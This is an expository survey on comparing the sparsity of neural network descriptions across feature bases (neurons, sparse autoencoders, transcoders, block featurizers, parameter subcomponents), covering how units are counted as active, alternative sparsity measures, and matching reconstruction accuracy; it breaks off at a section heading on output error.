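# Comparing the Sparsity of Neural Network Descriptions Across Feature Bases

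## Feature bases and sparse descriptions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and most methods in the field start by rewriting that list as a combination of parts that a person can study one at a time. A description is sparse when it uses few parts at once. Researchers have tried several kinds of parts, and they often favour the method that needs the fewest for a given accuracy. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what kinds of parts each method uses.

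### Activations in a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one place in its layers.

The model carries one such vector per token from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving out the token positions, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders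 Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Inside the MLP, a matrix turns the stream vector into a longer vector, a nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of that vector by itself, and a second matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to the width of the stream. Without the constant terms this is

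$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,h.$$

Each entry of h is a neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes a small four-layer model with a stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer.

Two of these vectors are easy to confuse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "MLP activations" for h, the vector before the down-projection, and "MLP outputs" for the down-projection's output. Both describe the same layer on the same token, but a count of active units means something different in each.

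### Why a vector has no sparsity of its own

The activation (1, 1) has two nonzero coordinates in the original axes, so describing it takes two units. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one points along (1, 1) and the other along (−1, 1), gives the same activation the coordinates (√2, 0), and describing it then takes one unit. The activation itself, including its length, does not change. The rotated axes are not sparser in general, because the activation (1, 0) takes one unit to describe in the original axes and two in the rotated ones.

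The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the mean number of units active per token, which Dunefsky and colleagues compute by running text through the model. Suppose that nine tokens in ten produce activations along (1, 1) and the tenth produces one along (1, 0). L0 is then 1.9 in the original axes and 1.1 in the rotated ones. Reversing the proportions swaps the two scores, so L0 depends on the data as well as the set of units.

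We can also keep the original axes and add the direction (1, 1) as a third unit. Every activation in the example then needs only one unit, so L0 falls to 1. Three directions in a plane are redundant, so they are not a basis in the strict mathematical sense, but researchers also call such sets "feature bases". If we added a separate unit for every activation in the data, L0 would always be 1, but the description would be no easier to understand than the data.

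### Privileged axes

The nonlinear function in the MLP makes the neuron axes special, so counting neurons is not arbitrary even though one can rotate the axes at will. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it maps (1, −1) to (1, 0) in the original axes. In the rotated axes, the same vector has coordinates (0, −√2), and ReLU returns (0, 0). Applying ReLU in different axes gives a different network, so the network itself determines which axes matter. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

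The residual stream, by contrast, has no privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues conclude. Layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it through matrices, so one can rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that takes input from it without changing what the model computes. This argument sets aside the normalisation step before each layer, which depends only slightly on the axes. The same conclusion applies to MLP outputs, which have already passed through the down-projection into the stream's space.

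Trained models do not fully fit the argument that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They suspect that the extreme values come from the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Training can therefore leave traces on the stream's axes, but the model can perform well without them, and a count of nonzero stream coordinates is little help in understanding how the model works.

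A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether single neurons are meaningful, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it does not guarantee that they are.

### More features than dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Individual neurons often do not correspond to single features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

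A rotation alone could produce polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features that each have their own neuron and rotates them by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but no information is lost, and reversing the rotation separates the features again. If rotation were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, the right rotation would make each neuron respond to a single feature.

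Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is harder to undo because no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all were usually present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each was usually absent. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but rare features seldom interfere.

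Shi and colleagues give a small example in which three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. Each feature is read off by projecting the activation onto its direction and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU turns them into the correct values of t, 0 and 0. If two features are present with strength t, each is read as t/2. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no features are present. The arrangement works as long as few features occur together.

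This is why researchers turned to dictionaries with more units than dimensions. A dictionary containing all three directions describes each single-feature activation with one unit, whereas two perpendicular axes sometimes need two. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three to a description doesn't change the activation it represents. Every activation therefore has infinitely many descriptions. Researchers in sparse coding and compressed sensing, two older fields concerned with recovering long vectors from few measurements, choose a description with few nonzero entries. Bricken and colleagues argue that only sparsity makes this recovery possible. Sparsity therefore has a technical purpose, whether or not it makes the descriptions readable.

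### What counts as a unit

Using MLP neurons as the feature basis requires no extra training. The MLP takes the residual stream vector as input, and each unit is one entry of h. Each active neuron adds a multiple of its column of the down-projection matrix to the stream. One can also count the coordinates of the MLP output, in which case each unit is an axis of the stream.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary for one kind of activation. An activation x goes in, and an approximation of the same activation comes out. Each learned unit, or latent, has a strength, computed by the encoder, and a direction $d_i$ of length one, stored in the decoder. In the version of Bricken and colleagues these are

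$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The b's are learned constants. The first term of the loss rewards accuracy, and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes the strengths towards zero. The L1 penalty is used instead of L0 because each latent's contribution to L0 jumps from zero to one when the latent becomes active, which provides no useful gradient for training. Raising λ makes the descriptions sparser but less accurate. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

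A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. The MLP's input goes in, and a prediction of the MLP's output comes out:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the loss

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1.$$

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes the model's activations. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because an SAE latent before an MLP can affect one after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer, through the residual stream, is the earlier latent's activation times the inner product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction.

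Their transcoders each cover a single layer, which makes them per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent takes its input from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}\, x^{\ell'}\big),$$

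where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. Training minimises the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty, which levels off as a latent grows stronger and so comes closer to a count than L1 does. If a piece of information matters in ten successive layers, a set of PLTs may need a latent for it in each, whereas a CLT can do with one.

Blocks enlarge the unit in another way. Some features have a shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, mention the days of the week, which models can arrange on a circle. A circle does not fit on a single direction, so an SAE covers it with many latents, each responsible for a short arc. The block-sparse featurizer of Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, groups latents into G blocks of b latents each. Its output is

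$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $z_g$ holds the b coordinates inside block g, the rows of $D_g$ are the block's directions, and S is the set of active blocks. In two of their three versions, S contains the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. The length of $z_g$ tells how strongly the feature is present, and its direction tells where on the shape the activation lies. With b = 1 the method reduces to a form of SAE.

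Fel and colleagues tested the block design on InceptionV1, an image classifier with well-known curve-detecting neurons. Each of these neurons, and each SAE latent, responds to a narrow range of orientations, but one block stayed active across all orientations. Sparsity here means the number of active blocks, regardless of how many coordinates each block uses. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* proposes a similar design, in which a single active block represents an entire feature. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, however, some features were still split, almost always across two blocks.

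Parameter subcomponents come from the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding vectors in parameter space that add up to the original model's parameters, that are simple, and of which as few as possible are needed on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

and allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. On an input x, piece c multiplies the vector $U_c$ by the single number $V_c^{\top}x$. A piece counts as active on a token when an auxiliary network, trained alongside the decomposition, estimates that removing it would change the model's output. A neuron or a latent is active when its own value is above zero, so "active" has already changed its meaning.

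The units also differ in size. The table shows how many numbers are needed to define one unit, excluding constant terms, in a model with the same dimensions as Bushnaq and colleagues' model (four layers, a residual stream of width 768, and 3,072 neurons per MLP).

| Unit | What goes in | What comes out | Numbers per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | Stream vector | Part of one MLP output | 1,536 |
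| SAE latent (on the stream) | Stream vector | Part of the same vector | 1,536 |
| PLT latent | Stream vector | Part of one MLP output | 1,536 |
| CLT latent | Stream vector | Part of one to four MLP outputs | 1,536 to 3,840 |
| Block of three latents (separate encoder and decoder) | Stream vector | Part of the same vector | 4,608 |
| Subcomponent of an MLP matrix | Input to that matrix | Part of that matrix's output | 3,840 |

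### Sparsity as a stand-in for understanding

Researchers want a description they can understand, but understandability is slow to measure. To compare transcoders with SAEs, Dunefsky and colleagues read the passages that most activated each of 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents, and judged whether the passages shared a pattern, without knowing which method a latent came from. They found a pattern for 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. L0 can be measured in minutes without a human reader. A low L0 is also desirable because a person can go through 50 active units on a token but not 3,072.

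Some learned units are worth the effort. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent is almost invisible in the neuron basis because its direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

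But a sparse description is not necessarily understandable, as the same paper argues with a simple example. Imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though at most one neuron is ever active. Bricken and colleagues report the same behaviour in real models trained for extreme sparsity. They expect this to be less of a problem in SAEs, which minimise squared error, but they found no single satisfactory measure of a good dictionary there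 either. For instance, the total information in a description did not generally track how interpretable its latents seemed. They instead used a combination of inspection, accuracy, how often latents were active, and tests on toy models.

The case for comparing counts across methods relies on Occam's razor. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the explanation that uses fewer objects for the same performance, "assuming the objects use a similar amount of computational machinery". The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Their decomposition uses 205 subcomponents per token on average, while Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active CLT latents. These counts are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the CLT is twice as sparse. The subcomponents cover the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model, while the CLT latents replace only the MLPs of a much larger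 one. A path through a single MLP also takes at least two subcomponents, one for each matrix.

L0 is hard to compare across feature bases, even on the same model and token. Fifty active SAE latents give 50 numbers, while 50 active blocks of three give 150. Fifty active CLT latents may each act on every later layer, while 50 active PLT latents each act on only one layer. All four descriptions have an L0 of 50, but it is far from clear that "50 active units" means the same thing in any two of them.

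## Deciding when a unit counts as active

Every L0 figure depends on a rule for telling active units from inactive ones. Most learned latents are exactly zero when inactive, so they are easy to classify. The neurons of most current language models are almost never exactly zero, so counting the active ones requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the count by a factor of several.

### Exact zeros and near zeros

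With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent that is off contributes nothing to the output. This is also true of TopK, another common design for SAEs and transcoders, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The number of nonzero values is therefore a natural measure for all three. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), an early study of sparse activity in transformers, used ReLU models for this reason, although GELU was already more common.

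GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU. For example,

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

is about −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5, and it is exactly zero only at z = 0. Most current models also use a gated MLP, which Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write in the form

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

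where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gated neuron is zero only if one of its two factors is. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports exact zeros for 94.8% of the values after ReLU and 0.0002% of the values after SiLU. The L0 of a SiLU layer is therefore practically its number of neurons, whatever the text. Many of the values are close to zero, but L0 ignores how close.

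Even with exact zeros, L0 depends on how the coefficients are computed as well as on the dictionary. An SAE's encoder estimates them in a single step, and another procedure may pick different latents from the same dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this on synthetic data with an average of 60 active directions per example. They kept the dictionaries of trained ReLU SAEs fixed and optimised the coefficients separately for each example. L0 fell from 67.4 to 63.8 for a dictionary of about 3,000 latents, but rose from 62.5 to 92.8 for one of about 9,000.

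### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a gated layer has eight neurons, with these values on one token:

$$h = (4,\; -3,\; 1,\; -0.6,\; 0.3,\; -0.06,\; 0.03,\; -0.01).$$

The magnitudes add up to 9. Depending on the rule, between two and eight of the neurons are active.

| Rule | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Not exactly zero | 8 |
| Magnitude of at least 0.1 | 5 |
| Magnitude of at least 0.5 | 4 |
| Value of at least 0.5, ignoring negative values | 2 |
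| Top-k with k = 3 | 3 |
| Fewest neurons that hold 90% of the total magnitude | 4 |
| Fewest neurons that hold 99% of the total magnitude | 6 |

A fixed threshold is the simplest remedy, but it is hard to find one that suits every layer. In LLaMA, a family of open models, the average size of a neuron's output grows with depth, according to *ReLU² Wins* (2024), so a threshold that is strict in an early layer can be lax in a late one. One solution is CATS, a method for speeding up models, which *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes and extends. CATS runs the model on up to 500 sample texts and picks a threshold on the gate values so that a chosen share of them, such as half, falls below it. This makes layers comparable, but the sparsity is then chosen in advance rather than measured.

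The same is true of top-k, which keeps the k strongest neurons in each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, recommend a k of around 64 when neurons serve as a baseline for learned dictionaries. They apply the limit to each layer separately because activation sizes vary so much between layers in many models. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has 34 layers, so k = 64 gives 2,176 active neurons per token. Since k fixes the count in advance, a comparison can only measure how well the description works at that count.

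Which units count as active also depends on whether "strongest" means largest in value or in magnitude. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) keeps the k largest values, with k = 10 in the main experiments, and treats only positive values as active. With k = 3, this rule would select 4, 1 and 0.3 from the example and leave out −3, which has the second-largest magnitude in the layer.

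Shabalin and Piotrowski split each gated neuron into two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, because the two signs occur for different inputs and have opposite effects. A gated neuron multiplies two projections of the input, one onto its gate direction and one onto its up direction. Its value is large and positive when both projections are large and positive, which happens for inputs along the sum of the two directions. Its value is large and negative when the gate projection is positive and the up projection is negative, which happens for inputs along their difference. The sum and the difference are nearly at right angles. The neuron adds its output direction to the stream when its value is positive and subtracts it when its value is negative. In Gemma 3 4B, splitting neurons by sign raises the number of available units per layer from 10,240 to 20,480. The count on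 a single token stays the same, because a neuron has only one sign at a time. But if a neuron is positive on one token and negative on the next, describing both tokens takes two units instead of one.

With a share-of-magnitude rule, the count can vary from token to token. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the smallest set S of entries for which

$$\sum_{i \in S} |h_i| \;\ge\; p \sum_i |h_i|.$$

Another rule counts the fewest units whose magnitudes add up to a share p of the layer's total. It needs no calibration data and adapts to the scale of each layer, but many tiny values can inflate the count. If one neuron has a value of 10 and 10,000 others have a value of 0.001, reaching a 90% share takes 8,001 neurons, whereas a threshold of 0.1 counts only one. It is also difficult to choose p. Szatkowski and colleagues raise the sparsity until a model retains just 99% of its original accuracy, and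 they call the result its critical sparsity. Even for a single model, this value varied substantially between tasks.

Luo, Song and colleagues look at the layer's output instead of the size of h. In *Sparsing Law* (2024), they write $n_i$ for the vector that neuron i adds to the MLP output, drop the set D of neurons whose vectors are shorter than some ε, and compute the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert \sum_{i \in D} n_i \rVert_2}{\lVert \text{MLP}(x) \rVert_2}.$$

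One rule sets a separate ε for each layer so that all layers have the same error, then increases that error until the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) is 1% higher. At equal sparsity, this rule did the least damage among those compared, which included a global threshold and top-k. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, it gave a count 61% lower than counting nonzero values. Counting nonzero values is easy in a ReLU model, but it includes many neurons that make hardly any difference.

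### Measures without a cut-off

Other measures use the sizes of the coefficients instead of sorting units into active and inactive. For a vector c with N entries, the L1 norm and its relatives are

$$\lVert c \rVert_1 = \sum_i |c_i|, \qquad \lVert c \rVert_p = \Big( \sum_i |c_i|^p \Big)^{1/p} \quad (0 < p < 1).$$

Lower values mean sparser vectors. As p approaches zero, the sum inside the brackets approaches L0. The Hoyer measure compares the L1 norm with the ordinary length:

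$$\text{Hoyer}(c) = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \lVert c \rVert_1 / \lVert c \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all entries are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the magnitudes sorted from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(N)}$, it is

$$\text{Gini}(c) = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c \rVert_1} \left( \frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N} \right).$$

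For Hoyer and Gini, higher values mean sparser vectors. The measures disagree even on vectors with four entries:

| Measure | a = (6, 6, 0, 0) | b = (8, 1, 1, 1) | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 4 | a |
| Entries above 2 | 2 | 1 | b |
| L1 | 12 | 11 | b |
| Lp with p = ½ | 24 | 34.0 | a |
| Hoyer | 0.59 | 0.66 | b |
| Gini | 0.50 | 0.48 | a |

Vector a uses fewer units, while b has most of its strength in one unit. By the Hoyer measure, b is sparser because squaring gives its largest entry more weight. The L1 result depends on scale. If a were (5, 5, 0, 0), its L1 would be 10 and a would be sparser by that measure.

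L1 has another problem when it is also the training penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can lower its loss by making every coefficient a little too small, which makes its reconstructions slightly less accurate. A low L1 may therefore reflect this shrinkage rather than fewer active units.

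### Rescaling a unit

Suppose a latent has a coefficient of 3 and a decoder vector d, so it contributes 3d to the output. Doubling the decoder vector and halving the coefficient leaves this contribution unchanged, since 1.5 × 2d = 3d. For a ReLU latent, halving the encoder weights and bias halves the coefficient on every input. The latent then adds 1.5 to L1 instead of 3 and falls below an activity threshold of 2, but L0 does not change.

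Rescaling all the latents equally doesn't change Hoyer or Gini, but rescaling only one does. Halving the first coefficient of a = (6, 6, 0, 0) gives (3, 6, 0, 0), which raises Hoyer from 0.59 to 0.66 and Gini from 0.50 to 0.58, though the output is the same. A top-k rule that ranks raw coefficients can also select different units after such a change.

An SAE could reduce its L1 penalty without limit by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues, and later Rajamanoharan and colleagues, fix the length of every decoder vector at one. Neurons have no such constraint. In a gated MLP, halving a neuron's up weights and doubling its output weights doesn't change what the model computes, so a threshold on raw neuron values depends on an arbitrary scale.

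Multiplying each value by the length of its output vector removes the arbitrariness. Ye and colleagues do this in one version of their top-k method. In the middle layers of the two models they highlight, the versions with and without this correction explained the same share of variance to three decimal places, so it seems to have mattered little there. Luo and colleagues' output-error rule needs no correction because it already uses the whole vector that a neuron adds.

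### Tests for sparsity measures

Signal-processing researchers faced the same choice earlier. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) applies six tests to fifteen measures, and four of the tests come from economists' work on inequality. Each test changes a vector in a way that should raise, lower or preserve its sparsity. The table gives the results for the measures above.

| Test | Change | Sparsity should | Measures that pass |
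|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some strength from a larger entry to a smaller one, keeping their order | fall | Lp, Hoyer, Gini |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same number | stay the same | L0, Hoyer, Gini |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every entry | fall | L1, Lp, Hoyer, Gini |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the vector | stay the same | Gini |
| Bill Gates | Make one very large entry larger still | rise | Hoyer, Gini |
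| Babies | Append a zero | rise | L0, L0 with a threshold, Hoyer, Gini |

Only the Gini index passes all six tests. Hoyer fails Cloning, which Hurley and Rickard concede is arguable for some uses. Their L0 counts the zeros in a vector, so it passes Babies. Interpretability researchers use L0 to mean the number of nonzero entries. Appending a zero doesn't change that count, so their version fails Babies and passes only Scaling.

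This doesn't make Gini the best choice for comparing feature bases. Adding four dead units to a = (6, 6, 0, 0) raises its Gini index from 0.50 to 0.75, although the description is no shorter and no easier to read. A wide dictionary full of unused latents would score well for the same reason. Cloning has a similar drawback, because a description with twice as many active units takes more work to go through, even if its strengths are distributed the same way. The tests suit someone who wants to know how unevenly strength is spread over a fixed set of units. An interpretability researcher wants to know how many units there are to examine, and L0 is closer to measuring that.

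### Are activations sparse at all?

An SAE trained with a sparsity penalty will return a sparse description of almost any data, with some loss of accuracy, so a low L0 is weak evidence that the activations themselves consist of a few features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to test directly whether they do in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They used sparse coding, which minimises the same kind of loss as an SAE (squared error plus λ times the L1 norm) but optimises the coefficients for each activation without an encoder.

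They considered four measures of sparsity: the average number of nonzero coefficients, the final value of the loss, the average coefficient norm, and a normalised loss. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the average loss per activation, $A_1$ for the average sum of an activation's coefficients and $A_\infty$ for the average of its largest coefficient. The last two measures are then

$$S_1 = \frac{A_1}{A_\infty}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda A_\infty} = S_1 + \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\lambda A_\infty}.$$

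If all active coefficients are equal, $S_1$ is the number of active features. A feature with half the strength of the largest counts as half a feature, so coefficients of (8, 1, 1, 1) give 11/8, or about 1.4. The normalised loss adds a penalty for the dictionary's reconstruction error.

Deng and colleagues first checked the measures on synthetic activations with 256 dimensions and 1,024 known features. Both $S_1$ and the normalised loss tracked the true sparsity up to about 20, then levelled off. The nonzero count was too high, possibly in part because of how they defined true sparsity. They drew each active feature's strength uniformly between 0 and 1 and took half the number of active features as the true sparsity, so a method that found exactly the right features would have a nonzero count twice that value.

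They also tried data that are not sparse combinations of features, such as Gaussian noise and a version of it with occasional very long vectors. $S_1$ and the normalised loss separated these from the sparse data. The nonzero count did not reliably pick out the data with long vectors, and the final loss did not reliably pick out the Gaussian noise.

The token embeddings of small BERT models, TinyStories models and the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo family had a much lower normalised loss than Gaussian noise. The number of active features grew more slowly than the embedding size. In four BERT models running on sentences from Wikipedia, every layer was sparse by this measure, and the first and last layers were the sparsest. The dictionaries explained more than 90% of the variance of the token embeddings and at least 98% of the variance in the Wikipedia experiment.

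This is reasonable evidence that activations are closer to sparse combinations than to unstructured noise. It is weaker evidence for any particular number of features, because the normalised loss estimates that number only if the activations really are sparse sums. The Gaussian control also varies equally in all directions, unlike the activations of trained models, so some of the gap may come from ordinary correlations between coordinates. The λ used to decompose the BERT layers differed between models, so comparing layers within a model is safer than comparing different models.

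### What an average hides

A description that uses 50 units on every token has an average L0 of 50, and so does one that uses 10 units on nine tokens out of ten and 410 on the tenth. The second description is far less helpful for studying the tenth token. Reporting the median and upper percentiles alongside the mean would show this difference. TopK latents avoid such variation by using the same number of units on every token, but Shi and colleagues note that this gives equal sparsity to examples that may contain different amounts of structure. BatchTopK, a later variant, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some can use more units than others.

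Some units are active on almost every token, so we learn almost nothing about the text from knowing that they are active. Ten such units make up a fifth of the count in a description with an L0 of 50. If one of them has the same strength on every token, we can delete it and add its contribution to the decoder's constant term, which lowers L0 by one without changing the output. If its strength varies, the strength carries information, but L0 doesn't measure it.

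Dead units, which are never active, don't affect L0, but they increase the dictionary width and so make activations look sparser when sparsity is expressed as a share of the available units. For example, one open-source transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 latents, of which Shabalin and Piotrowski found 67% active at least once in their sample of web text. Its L0 of 47 is 0.018% of all latents or 0.027% of the live ones. In a similar transcoder for Qwen 3 14B, 99% of the latents were live. The measured share of live latents depends on the amount of text, because a latent that responds to one token in ten million will usually look dead in a sample of one million.

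### Making a count reproducible

To make an L0 measurement repeatable, a report has to specify the model, the layers, the vector whose entries it counts, and whether a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate units. It also has to give the rule for counting a unit as active, with its numerical setting, and specify whether the rule applies to signed values, magnitudes, or magnitudes multiplied by the length of the output vector. If the cut-off comes from calibration data or a permitted loss of accuracy, the report should describe the data or give the permitted loss. For a learned dictionary, it should explain how the coefficients were obtained, and for units with a causal criterion, such as parameter subcomponents, how large an effect makes a unit active.

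The count of active units depends as much on the sample as on the rule for calling a unit active. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave out the first two token positions of each passage when they evaluate transcoders, and a count that includes those positions may differ. A report should give the dataset, the number of tokens, the spread of the count across tokens, and the numbers of dead and always-on units. It should also make clear whether a total covers one layer or all of them, and one token or a whole prompt. In the circuits of Arora and colleagues, a neuron that matters at five token positions counts as five nodes, but a list of distinct neurons would include it once.

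## Matching the accuracy of the descriptions

A description with no active units has an L0 of zero, which is as sparse as possible, but it is useless because it replaces every activation with the same constant vector. Principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the axes to line up with the directions of greatest variance, rebuilds every activation perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes PCA as a baseline. Most methods can reach any L0 between these two extremes, but their accuracy changes with it. We therefore have to compare the sparsity of methods at the same accuracy, and the result can depend on how we measure accuracy.

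### Error in the activation

The fraction of variance unexplained compares a description's squared error with that of always predicting the average activation μ:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 is perfect, an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the average, and values above 1 are possible. For a transcoder, the MLP output replaces x. Some papers, such as *Aligned Training* (2026), report 1 − FVU and call it explained variance. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out that mean squared error without the denominator is hard to compare between layers or models because it grows with the size of the activations.

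Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) show in *TRAIL-UKB* how misleading a comparison can be without such a measure. They studied a small transformer trained on the diagnosis histories of about 500,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. They compared SAEs on its two layers with simpler sparse descriptions, including one that keeps only the raw coordinates (out of 256) that exceed a threshold. For each unit, they searched for a simple rule that predicts when it is active, such as "the diagnosis is reflux and the patient also has gastritis". They scored the rules on new patients with a version of the Matthews correlation, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is chance.

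| Description | Active units per token and layer | Median rule score | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded raw coordinates | 14.0 | 0.751 | 0.809 |
| SAE | 18.3 | 0.699 | 0.002 |
| Thresholded principal components | 14.1 | 0.636 | 0.786 |
| Learned dictionary, top-k | 14.0 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| Random directions, top-k | 14.0 | 0.220 | 0.672 |

The raw coordinates are sparser than the SAE latents and easier to capture with rules, but they leave 81% of the variance unexplained. A rule score covers only the units in a description, so it doesn't measure what the description leaves out. Antal and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE had about four more active units per token, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference in unexplained variance. The raw coordinates may still describe a small part of the activation well.

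FVU is also limited because it counts an error of a given size the same in every direction, even if the model relies on one direction and ignores another. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal L0 but differ in what a linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to the activations) can recover. The proof uses two reconstructions of the same activations, each with one active unit per activation and the same total error. The first preserves the probe for one coordinate and distorts the probe for the other, and the second does the reverse. Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that protects linear probes. In three pairs of runs, this term reduced the distortion of the probes' predictions by 10.6 to 11.4%, while the normalised squared error changed by at most 0.31%.

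### Error in the output

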